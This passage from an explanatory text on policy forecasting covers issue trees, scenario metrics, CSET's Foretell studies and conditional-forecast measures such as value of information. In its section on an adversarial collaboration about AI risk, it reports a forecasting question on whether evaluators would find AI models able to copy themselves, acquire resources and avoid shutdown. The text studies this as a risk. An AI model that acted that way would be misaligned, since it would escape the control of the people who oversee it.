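A second draft, "Will the UK government hold an AI emergency exercise by 31 December 2028?", doesn't define "AI emergency exercise". It's unclear whether six officials talking through a scenario for two hours would count, or a cyber-attack exercise in which the attackers happen to use AI. Nobody could resolve the question if the exercise were secret. And if any meeting counted, most forecasters would probably put "yes" close to 100%, and we would learn nothing from the answer about whether the country could cope.

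The version in the table specifies who must take part, what has to go wrong, what counts as success and where the result must appear. The writer would still need to define "essential service", perhaps by borrowing the list in existing cyber-security regulations. A more serious flaw is that a "no" could mean that the participants failed to restore the service, that nobody held an exercise, or that ministers didn't publish the report. Only a failed exercise is direct evidence that the country couldn't cope. It would be better to ask one question about whether a report will appear and another about whether the participants will have restored the service, with the second cancelled if no report appears.

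### Testing the tree

Think Insights advises checking every pair of branches for double counting and asking what is missing, because a tree can look tidy and still have overlaps and gaps. Five end points make only ten pairs, so checking them doesn't take long.

The questions on technical safeguards and staff overlap, although they are on different branches. A larger institute will run more long tests, so it will have more chances to find a model that withstands 100 hours of attack. If a future government closed the institute, both questions would probably resolve "no", even if the developers' safeguards had not changed. A better safeguards question would accept results from several independent testers.

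The tree has a gap if all five questions could resolve "yes" and the country still be unprepared. For example, a foreign company could put an AGI online for anyone to download, and a British power to forbid releases might not apply to it. The tree therefore needs a branch for cooperation with other governments. People easily overlook branches that a diagram leaves out, so the person who drew it is badly placed to check for gaps alone. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* treats a decomposition as one person's model of the world, and suggests that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. It also points out that correcting a flawed model is much easier than producing one from nothing. That is a good reason to show critics a draft, though some of them should sketch their own tree first, or they may only make small changes to the draft.

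A signal should have a real chance of going either way, unlike the loose version of the exercise question. People should also agree beforehand on what each answer would mean. The number of AI incidents that companies report to the government could be a signal for incident response, but a rise could mean either that more is going wrong or that companies have become more honest. If the experts can't agree which, forecasters could predict the number perfectly without anyone knowing whether a rise was good news.

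Finally, signals should change before the outcome does. Employment five years after AGI would measure economic adjustment better than the length of unemployment benefit, but it would come much too late. Benefit rules change earlier, and the 2028 deadlines leave two years to act. Early signals are less closely tied to the outcome, though, because a government could lengthen the benefit in 2028 and shorten it again in 2030.

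### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank behind the forecasting platform Foretell, tried this kind of decomposition on the future of the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes the steps. The team first interviewed officials, people in the technology industry and academics about how they would measure the state of the relationship and what they thought shaped it. Most of the answers were too broad to forecast, so the team found one or more metrics for each. The interviewees forecast those metrics, and then the Foretell crowd did the same.

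The resulting tree in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns* had two outcome measures, six factors and 19 metrics. It separated measures of the relationship from influences on it, which many issue trees don't do. For each factor, it also showed whether the interviewees thought an increase would improve or harm the relationship, or were divided.

CSET sorted 17 stakeholders into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. It then looked for metrics on which the two groups' forecasts differed, and compared both groups' forecasts with more than 2,700 from nearly 400 members of the crowd. The two groups differed by a statistically significant amount on three metrics. The optimists expected the big technology companies to have higher revenue and more defence contracts, and their contract forecast for 2024 was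 half a billion dollars higher. The other group expected more Americans to have low confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three.

Some of these differences explain the disagreement better than others. Defence contracts are arguably part of the relationship, so people who expected a better relationship would naturally expect more contracts too. Confidence in the military looks more like a cause, so the difference there is more informative. There were also only 17 stakeholders, and comparing two groups on 19 metrics at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant difference by chance, even if the groups agreed about everything.

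The most useful finding may have been a disagreement over whether a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would, and nobody in the other group agreed. Even a perfect forecast of the sector's revenue would not have settled this. The study gave policymakers a list of the points on which the stakeholders differed, along with the crowd's view of those that forecasts could address. It didn't produce a probability that the relationship would improve, and CSET called it a proof of concept.

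Cultivate Labs has since run a longer exercise on microelectronics for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Cuspera, a site that collects software customers' stories, the exercise lasted a year and included workshops, expert reviews and a decomposition map. Quarterly reports showed how likely the scenarios were and how expert judgement had changed. A customer story is weak evidence, and this one doesn't establish whether the exercise improved any decisions.

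### What is easy to count

The trade-off between rigour and relevance applies to trees too, and even careful ones tend to favour what somebody already counts. The readiness tree includes a question about how many people the institute employs because a government can answer it in one line. It omits whether those people understand the systems they test and whether the public would believe official instructions in an emergency, because no convenient number exists for either, not because anyone judged them unimportant.

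A panel of judges can fill part of the gap, with the drawbacks already described. An easier precaution is to leave the branch on the tree and label it "no signal found", so that readers know the combined result doesn't cover it.

Practitioners usually say that issue trees are meant to change. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* advises teams to reconsider a decomposition when a question resolves in a surprising way or contradicts a key assumption. CSET hoped that a record of people's expectations would make surprises harder to ignore. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends reviewing questions for both policy relevance and ease of forecasting, and improving them over time with feedback from decision-makers.

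Revision helps with questions already on the tree. If the institute reached 400 staff and its inspections didn't improve, somebody would notice that headcount was a poor signal. But a missing branch has no questions whose answers could surprise anyone, so revision can't reveal the gap. Someone has to look for missing branches deliberately, for instance by asking after each real incident whether anything on the tree would have given warning.

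Frequent changes to the questions also make it harder to compare one year with the next. If a team replaces three questions and the outlook improves, the country may be better prepared, or the new questions may be easier to pass. The team can check which by keeping the old questions open for another year alongside the new ones.

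## From scenarios to metrics

Imagining a future scenario, even an unlikely one, can reveal missing branches that are hard to spot by looking at an issue tree. The readiness tree, for example, had no branch for a foreign company putting an AGI online. British officials who imagined this would soon want to know which foreign regulator to contact and whether anyone there had agreed to respond.

A scenario describes one way the future could go, without giving its probability. Planners usually write several and try out their decisions in each. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from an AI winter, in which progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The Centre describes them as "not predictive". The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* likewise says in its introduction that 2035 might vaguely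 resemble one of its scenarios, but that this isn't their main purpose.

This makes scenarios hard to judge. As the National Academy of Public Administration (2016) pointed out, the value of forecasting depends directly on its accuracy, while the benefits of scenarios are indirect and harder to measure. Planners also can't tell from scenarios alone how much to spend on each possibility. If a policy works in four scenarios out of five, they still have to decide whether the fifth is likely enough to justify paying to prepare for it.

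A probability is hard to interpret on its own. A 7% chance of conflict in the South China Sea within six months could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how likely the reader previously thought a conflict was and what it would lead to.

The methods below ask forecasters about measurable things that would differ between scenarios. Attaching a probability to a finished scenario doesn't work well, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true in full.

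### Three worlds for 2025

Foretell, the Georgetown forecasting platform, tried this in 2020. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) starts with two uncertainties: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise, and whether the AI industry would prosper. It presents scenarios for three of the four combinations.

| Scenario | US-China tensions | AI industry | The world in 2025 |
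|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic & Securitized | High | Declining | The world economy hasn't recovered from a slump, the two economies have almost completely separated, and private money for speculative AI projects has dried up while defence funding has grown |
| Virtually Integrated | Low | Booming | Shared interests in trade have calmed the rivalry, technology companies hire remotely around the world, and demand for automation is high |
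| Tense Economic-Security Balance | High | Booming | Defence budgets have risen, and the industry's appetite for foreign talent and free trade clashes with security worries |

In June 2020, Page and colleagues left out the fourth combination, a calm world with a weak AI industry, because its most likely cause was an AI winter, which would make AI less central to security policy. By October they gave a different reason, that experts considered the combination unlikely. Either reason could justify leaving it out, but forecasts that pointed towards it would have had no scenario to support.

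Aiken and Page next worked backwards to "predictors", the trends they would expect to see 3 to 18 months ahead if the world were moving towards a given scenario. These are much like the drivers in an issue tree. They then looked for metrics for each predictor. Rising tensions, for example, could show up in trade, visas for Chinese nationals or public opinion. They had the most trouble measuring the distinctive features of the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, and were still "seeking suggestions" for ways to measure growing disputes over open research, migration and supply chains.

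### Measuring a surprise

Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters at the time, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. They saw each metric's past values and forecast its future ones. Page and colleagues also projected the past values forward with exponential smoothing, a standard formula that gives recent data more weight. They called the gap between the two forecasts the trend departure, and scaled it by the uncertainty of the projection:

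$$\text{scaled trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{historical projection}}{\text{projection's 95\% confidence interval}}$$

The confidence interval is the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time if past patterns continue. For American trade in goods with China in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion, so the departure was 0.9. (It was really −0.9, but Page and colleagues reversed the sign because falling trade was a sign of tension.)

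Scaling each departure by the projection's interval makes it possible to compare trade with visas or opinion polls. But if relations deteriorate in a series of shocks, each shock can widen the interval and make the next one look less surprising. In 2019, trade was $109 billion below its projection, or 1.5 times the interval of $71 billion. That drop made the series look more erratic, which helped widen the later interval to $156 billion. The shortfall expected for 2021 scored 0.9 against this wider interval, but would have scored 2.0 against the old one.

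The predictor for tensions combined four metrics. Trade had a departure of 0.9, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals 1.1, unfavourable American opinion of China 0.5, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0. The simple average is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0}{4} \approx 0.6.$$

Someone who thought trade especially important and the incursions unimportant could give them weights of 50% and 10%, with 20% for each of the others:

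$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.8.$$

The zero for incursions means only that the crowd expected them to follow their existing trend. If that trend was rising, forecasters could expect more incursions every year and the metric would still add nothing to the measure of tension.

The five predictors came out as follows.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Scenarios it favoured |
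|---|---|---|
| Rising US-China tensions | 0.6 | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Rising defence investment in AI research | 0.2 | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Rising commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Virtually Integrated; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Rising migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Domestic & Securitized |
| Growing remote technology work | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated |

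Page and colleagues concluded that the two tense scenarios were nearly tied, with commercial investment mildly favouring the Tense Economic-Security Balance. They didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because with so few metrics this would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. The table suggests they were right. If each departure counts as positive for the scenarios it favours and negative for those it contradicts, the simple averages are about 0.9 for Virtually Integrated, 0.3 for the Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. Virtually Integrated, which they had ruled out, would have come first, almost entirely because the pandemic had led so many software engineers to work from home.

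More basically, trend departures shouldn't be read as evidence for a scenario because they measure how surprising an observation is, not how much more likely it is in one scenario than in another. Suppose someone gives each of the two tense scenarios a 40% chance and Virtually Integrated 20%. They think a steep fall in trade has a 60% chance in either tense scenario and a 20% chance in Virtually Integrated. If they see the fall, they should lower Virtually Integrated to about 8% and raise each tense scenario to about 46%. The fall wouldn't help them choose between the two tense scenarios, however large it was.

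### The crowd against the projection

After 16 of the metric questions had resolved, CSET checked whether the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than the historical projections. For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. Measured in intervals of $151 billion, the crowd expected a departure of −0.8 from the projection, and the actual departure was −0.5. The crowd overestimated the fall, but its error of 0.3 was smaller than the projection's error of 0.5.

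Over all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.55. The crowd did better on eight questions, the projection did better on three, and five were close enough to count as ties. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, the crowd would still do better on at least eight of the eleven questions that weren't ties about one time in nine. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer, although CSET found that using earlier forecasts made little difference in the cases it checked.

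The mistakes weren't independent either. Four of the crowd's biggest misses came in two pairs, one about Defense Department spending on AI and the other about facial recognition. The crowd expected both defence contracts and grants for AI to exceed their projections, but both fell short. The shortfall matters because rising defence investment was one of the predictors that had favoured the two tense scenarios.

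### 2025 as it turned out

2025 looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance on the two uncertainties that Aiken and Page started with. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and China's on American goods reached 125%, before a series of truces brought them down. Using American statistics, RIA Novosti's *Торговля США и Китая в 2025 году сократилась на треть* (2026) put the year's trade between the two countries at $414.7 billion, almost a third less than in 2024. Meanwhile, the AI industry boomed. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States nearly doubled, largely because of chips and electronics for AI, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *رسوم ترمب تخفض العجز التجاري مع الصين لأدنى مستوى في 21 سنة*.

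Of the other two scenarios, Domestic & Securitized was right that trade would fall, but trade of more than $400 billion is far from the nearly complete separation it described. Virtually Integrated was right about the technology boom but wrong about calmer relations. Even the scenario that fitted best was partly right for the wrong reason. It attributed the boom to the pandemic increasing public interest in health screening, driverless cars and factory robots, and it didn't mention chatbots.

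The 2020 metrics therefore pointed the right way overall, since they counted against Virtually Integrated and slightly favoured the Tense Economic-Security Balance. This result deserves little weight, because two of the three scenarios had high tensions, which anyone following the news in 2020 might have expected without a forecasting platform. The defence spending forecasts were also wrong, and the largest departure, for remote work, favoured a scenario that didn't happen.

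The trade metric also varied more than its final value suggests. Lenta.ru's *Торговля США и Китая обрушилась* (2026) reported that in 2025 imports from China fell by 30% to $308.4 billion and exports to China by 26% to $106.3 billion. These figures imply total trade of roughly $580 billion in 2024, more than in 2019 before adjusting for inflation. Someone looking only at the 2024 level might have concluded that relations had recovered, a year before the tariffs went above 100%.

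The choice of source matters too. Sputnik's *China-US Trade Down 18.7% in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese customs put trade between the two countries at $559.7 billion that year. That is $145 billion more than the American figure for 2025, and almost exactly the American figure for 2019. An analyst who mistakenly compared the American figure for 2019 with the Chinese figure for 2025 would see almost no change and miss the fall in the American figures.

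Bilateral trade may not be a good measure of economic separation. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told senators that China's share of American imports had fallen to about 9%, the lowest since it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, according to *US-China trade deficit falls to 20-year low* (2026). He credited the government's tariffs. But Chinese companies have increasingly sent goods through other countries, including Mexico and Vietnam, and Al-Eqtisadiah reported record American deficits with both. Some of the apparent separation is probably rerouted trade.

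### The crowd as arbiter

The 2021 study of the Defense Department and Silicon Valley used scenarios on a smaller scale. Interviewers asked people to imagine that in five years the relationship was better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. Those reasons became the factors in the issue tree described earlier. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) then tested whether a crowd could help settle a dispute between people who expected different futures.

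Of the 17 stakeholders, ten expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. The seven who didn't expect improvement formed one group for the comparison. For trends with past data, stakeholders only had to choose one of five bands, such as "on trend" or "above trend", while 382 members of the crowd gave precise numbers. These were the forecasts for the three metrics on which the two groups differed significantly.

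| Metric | Stakeholders expecting improvement | Other stakeholders | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual defence contracts with those companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd's agreement with the less optimistic group did not show that the group was right, because the forecasts were for 2024 and nobody could check them in 2021. The crowd could also update its forecasts until November, whereas the stakeholders answered once. On two other metrics, funding for private technology companies and for start-ups, Page thought the crowd's higher forecasts probably reflected figures that came out after the stakeholders answered. A crowd used to settle such disagreements may therefore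 be more accurate because it has seen more recent evidence, without having better judgement.

Even a correct revenue forecast from the crowd couldn't have settled the larger debate, because about a quarter of the stakeholders thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship and slightly more thought it would worsen it. Page therefore didn't say what the forecast implied for the relationship. The evidence that the two groups differed on this point was suggestive but not firm, since only four people expected a stronger sector to help and the difference had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

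The survey's wording helps explain the difference over contracts. It defined a better relationship as a greater flow of resources such as information, technology and talent between the department and the companies. People's expectations for the relationship correlated with their contract forecasts at 0.7, the strongest correlation in the study. The crowd's forecast was a useful check on the optimists' numbers, but it didn't explain their optimism.

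The crowd was, however, more hopeful than either group about employee protests, which most stakeholders thought would damage the relationship. It gave a 25% chance of an employee protest against defence work at a big technology company in the following year, while the optimists gave 38% and the other group 56%. It also expected American political polarisation to be worse than either group did. Combining these forecasts into an overall judgement would require weights, which the study didn't estimate.

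In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, stakeholders considered Chinese military aggression the most important factor, yet the two groups' forecasts showed no consistent difference on it. For example, stakeholders disagreed about the chance that China would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months, but their answers didn't correlate with their expectations for the relationship. The crowd could forecast whether China would fire, but its forecast wouldn't explain why some stakeholders were more hopeful than others. The two groups may have differed mainly about how strongly each factor affects the relationship, or about things that no metric covered. Several stakeholders mentioned the Defense Department's culture and the regulation of AI, which are both hard to measure.

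Page suggested extending the method to forecasts of what would happen if a policy were adopted and if it weren't. Foretell had already asked a similar pair of questions about Chinese visas, one assuming that Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and the other that Joe Biden would.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman developed integrated strategic forecasting at RAND and Metaculus. The method combines scenarios and forecasts in a repeating cycle. A team of project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results first agrees on the topic, purpose and timescale. The team then writes scenarios in the usual way, focusing on influences that are both important and uncertain. A predictable influence belongs in every scenario, so it can't distinguish between them.

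Next, the team breaks the scenarios into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. It prioritizes questions with a high value of information, meaning those whose answers it expects to change people's beliefs about the larger issue the most. A forecasting map shows which signal and driver each question belongs to, so readers can trace a forecast back to the scenario it came from.

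In the invented story where a foreign company puts an AGI online, one driver would be control over releases abroad, and a signal would be an agreement between governments to warn each other about them. That signal might become the question "Will the United Kingdom and the United States publish an agreement by 31 December 2028 that obliges each to warn the other before a company on its territory makes a general-purpose AI model available for download?" A clairvoyant would still need a definition of "general-purpose" to answer it, but the question is much easier to forecast than the story.

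Suppose forecasters put the chance of an agreement at 10%. Officials could then plan on the basis that they would probably get no formal warning if the release happened. The 10% isn't the probability of the scenario, because the release may not happen even without an agreement. If the two governments did sign an agreement, the team would have to work out why it had been surprised and perhaps rewrite the scenario.

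The team feeds the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios along with their probabilities. In Page's example, forecasters estimated the chance that the United States would acknowledge within a year that it had used an autonomous drone to kill someone. Several considered whether Russia or China would use one first and prompt the Americans to respond. The crowd's forecast of 17% doesn't describe that sequence of events, but a scenario writer could use it. At the end of each round, the team briefs policymakers, ideally during their regular planning, and then starts again.

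The cycle deals with some of Foretell's difficulties. Choosing questions by their value of information should favour metrics that distinguish between scenarios, and regular reviews can help the team notice when a metric such as bilateral trade has stopped measuring what it was supposed to. But people still have to judge what a forecast means for a scenario, and a team attached to its scenarios could explain away almost any surprising answer. Writing down beforehand which answers would count against each scenario would make that harder.

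Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman call their approach exploratory. Scoring the forecasts would show whether the crowd was accurate, but not whether the scenarios helped anyone or whether combining scenarios with forecasts was worth the effort. A fairer test would give some planning teams only scenarios, some only forecasts and some both, then compare how early they noticed changes and how well their plans held up. Nobody seems to have published such a test for integrated strategic forecasting.

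Such a test would take years, and forecasting programmes don't always last that long. Foretell moved from Georgetown to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, whose Forecasting Initiative has now closed. The initiative's archive lists 409 published questions, 298 of them scored, but nobody can add or update forecasts.

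## Conditional forecasts and what a sub-question can tell you

Integrated strategic forecasting favours questions with a high value of information, so a team using it needs a way to measure that value. The usual measure starts with two conditional forecasts. For an ultimate question $U$ and a sub-question $c$, a forecaster estimates $P(U|c)$, the probability of $U$ if the answer to $c$ is "yes", and $P(U|\text{not }c)$, its probability if the answer is "no".

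Suppose a named panel will declare at the end of 2030 whether the United Kingdom is ready for AGI, and let $U$ be the event that it declares the country ready. Let $c$ be the event, from the readiness tree, that an Act in force on 31 December 2028 gives a public body the power to forbid the release of an AI model on safety grounds. Suppose a forecaster gives $U$ a 10% chance and $c$ a 20% chance, and would raise $U$ to 30% on learning that $c$ had happened.

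These three numbers determine the fourth. By the law of total probability, which also gave the overall sales forecast in the example of the competitor's launch,

$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U|c) + P(\text{not }c)\,P(U|\text{not }c).$$

Here $0.10 = 0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times P(U|\text{not }c)$, so $P(U|\text{not }c)$ must be $0.04/0.80$, or 5%.

The forecaster's current 10% is therefore a weighted average of the forecasts they would make if the Act passed and if it didn't. If its passage would raise their forecast, its failure to pass must lower it. Passage can raise the forecast a lot while failure barely lowers it only if the Act has almost no chance of passing.

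The law also limits how large an update can be. Since $P(c)\,P(U|c)$ can't exceed $P(U)$, this forecaster can't raise their probability of $U$ above 50% on learning of the Act. If they raised it to 60%, they would have to give $U$ a probability of −2.5% without the Act. The limit is severe for people who think $U$ very unlikely. Someone who gives $U$ a probability of 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%.

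### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus (2023) introduced "conditional pairs", each of which joins two ordinary yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. People forecast the child twice, once assuming the answer to the parent is yes and once assuming it is no. In one pair, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

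Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition matches the parent question's outcome. If Bing missed 5% and Alphabet's value fell below $1 trillion, Metaculus would score the 44% like a forecast on any other question that resolved "yes", and would not score the 56%. This is fair, because no one can observe what would have happened to Alphabet if Bing had done better. It also means that a single pair of forecasts can't show whether the crowd was right about the 12-point difference, which is its estimate of how much Bing matters.

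Over many conditional pairs, Metaculus could still check whether child questions with a 56% conditional forecast resolve "yes" about 56% of the time. But when a parent is unlikely, forecasters have little reason to think hard about the "yes" branch. And if the child question is something like whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, even the forecast that remains after the parent resolves can't be scored for decades.

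### Value of information

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed experts to find informative questions. The paper defines value of information (VOI) as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between a person's belief after learning the answer and their belief before. Economists use the same phrase for a different quantity, the worth of an answer to someone making a decision.

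The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question where the forecast changes from $q$ to $p$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes $p$ expects from reporting $p$ instead of $q$. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. VOI weights the divergence for each answer by the chance of that answer:

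$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not }c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

For the Act, moving from 10% to 30% yields 0.222 bits, and moving from 10% to 5% yields 0.024 bits. The value of information (VOI) is therefore $0.20 \times 0.222 + 0.80 \times 0.024$, or about 0.064 bits.

That number means little until one knows how much there was to learn. The best possible sub-question would settle $U$ completely, and its VOI would equal the entropy of $U$, a standard measure of uncertainty:

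$$H(U) = -P(U)\log_2 P(U) - \big(1-P(U)\big)\log_2\big(1-P(U)\big).$$

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.469 bits for an event with a 10% chance. Dividing VOI by entropy gives the percent of maximum VOI (POM VOI). For the Act, POM VOI is $0.064/0.469$, or about 14%, so the answer should remove about a seventh of the forecaster's uncertainty.

The answer reduces the forecaster's uncertainty only on average. News that the Act had passed would leave the forecaster less certain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is, and the entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. News that it hadn't passed would lower the entropy to 0.29 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.41 bits, which is 0.064 below the starting entropy. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues equate the divergence with the fall in entropy after a "yes" alone, but the two are equal only when averaged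 over both answers.

The table compares the Act with two other invented sub-questions, keeping $P(U)$ at 10%.

| Event | $P(c)$ | $P(U\mid c)$ | $P(U\mid\text{not }c)$ | VOI (bits) | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Act lets a public body forbid releases | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 | 14% |
| A treaty halts the development of more capable AI until governments have put agreed safeguards in place | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 0.026 | 5.5% |
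| The AI Security Institute has at least 400 staff | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0.021 | 4.5% |

A treaty would greatly change the forecaster's view, but the question about it has less than half the VOI of the question about the Act, and only a little more than the one about staff. About 98% of the treaty question's VOI comes from the one case in a hundred where the treaty exists. In the other 99 cases, the forecast only falls from 10% to 9.2%. Dramatic events can still be worth watching for, since a government may want a plan ready if one occurs, but they are poor choices for a short list of questions meant to track readiness.

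VOI also depends on the base of the logarithm. Sample code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on this kind of elicitation, labels its results bits but uses base 10, which would give 0.019 for the Act instead of 0.064. POM VOI is the same in any base.

### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person's beliefs. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far an answer should narrow a disagreement between two people. Let $D_{\text{now}}$ be their current disagreement about $U$, found by taking the divergence from each person's forecast to the other's and adding the two. Let $D_c$ and $D_{\text{not }c}$ be their disagreement after a "yes" and after a "no". Then

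$$\text{VOD} = D_{\text{now}} - \big[w\,D_c + (1-w)\,D_{\text{not }c}\big],$$

where $w$ is a compromise between their two probabilities for $c$. To find it, one converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back. Dividing VOD by $D_{\text{now}}$ gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove. A negative VOD means that the two people should end up further apart.

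Two hypothetical officials put the chance of a "ready" verdict at 10% and 60%. Both would say 90% if the Act were in force and 5% if it weren't. They differ only on how likely the Act is to be in force, which the first puts at 6% and the second at 65%. Learning whether it is in force would therefore remove all of their disagreement about the verdict.

If both officials instead gave the Act the same chance, learning the answer wouldn't, on average, change the gap between their forecasts in percentage points, provided the more hopeful official stayed more hopeful whatever the answer. This is because each official's forecast after the answer would, on average, equal their forecast now. A sub-question can therefore be expected to narrow that gap between such people only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

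### Sceptics and worriers about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report on a study that used both measures. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The study's ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

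The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about this. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had eleven domain experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

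Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for sub-questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For every sub-question they gave $P(c)$ and $P(U|c)$, and the researchers calculated $P(U|\text{not }c)$ with the law of total probability.

The two months of argument barely changed the forecasts. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who have taken part in other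 adversarial collaborations, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sub-question that most narrowed the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

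For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to close about 5% of the disagreement. The sceptic in that pair put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. The sceptic would barely move whatever METR found, while the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% after a "yes" and fall to 19.4% after a "no". A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Their compromise probability for a "yes" was 22%, so the measure gives most weight to the narrower gap.

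The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48. That figure seems to come from reducing the original gap by 5.35%, the share of the divergence removed. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. Either way, roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain.

Nearly all of the expected narrowing arises because the concerned participant thought a "yes" was 31.5% likely, while the measure uses the compromise of 22%. With this lower probability, the participant's estimate of the risk falls on average. Using a compromise can also make a disagreement grow. Another sub-question asked whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. In the median pair for that question, the concerned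 participant would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic would stay at practically zero. The sceptic thought a "yes" was only 1% likely and the concerned participant 20%. The expected disagreement grows by 10% with their compromise of about 5%, but would hardly change with the concerned participant's own 20%.

Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters and had a median POM VOI of 1.2%, while the concerned group's was about alignment researchers and had a median of 2.4%. Some popular questions, such as whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, made no difference to the median person in either group.

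The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce the disagreement much, because if one could, they would already disagree less. The example of the two officials shows that this isn't necessarily so. The groups differed about METR's findings, much as the officials differed about the Act, but they also disagreed about what the answer would mean, and a "no" would have lowered the concerned group's median only to about 23%.

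Much of the dispute also seems to be about what happens after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being (40% and 30%, respectively). No question that resolves by 2030 could provide much evidence about a difference of four centuries. There were also few participants, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed, so the 5% is weak evidence about more ordinary disputes.

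### Acting on a conditional forecast

Because conditional forecasts don't describe cause and effect, a government could go badly wrong by acting on them. The METR question shows how.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI models will have the dangerous abilities, and that evaluators would detect them 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the models have the abilities and 10% if they don't, which makes 18% overall. The evaluators have a 30% chance of reporting a danger. The two conditional forecasts are then 30% after a report and

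$$\frac{0.18 - 0.30 \times 0.30}{0.70} \approx 13\%$$
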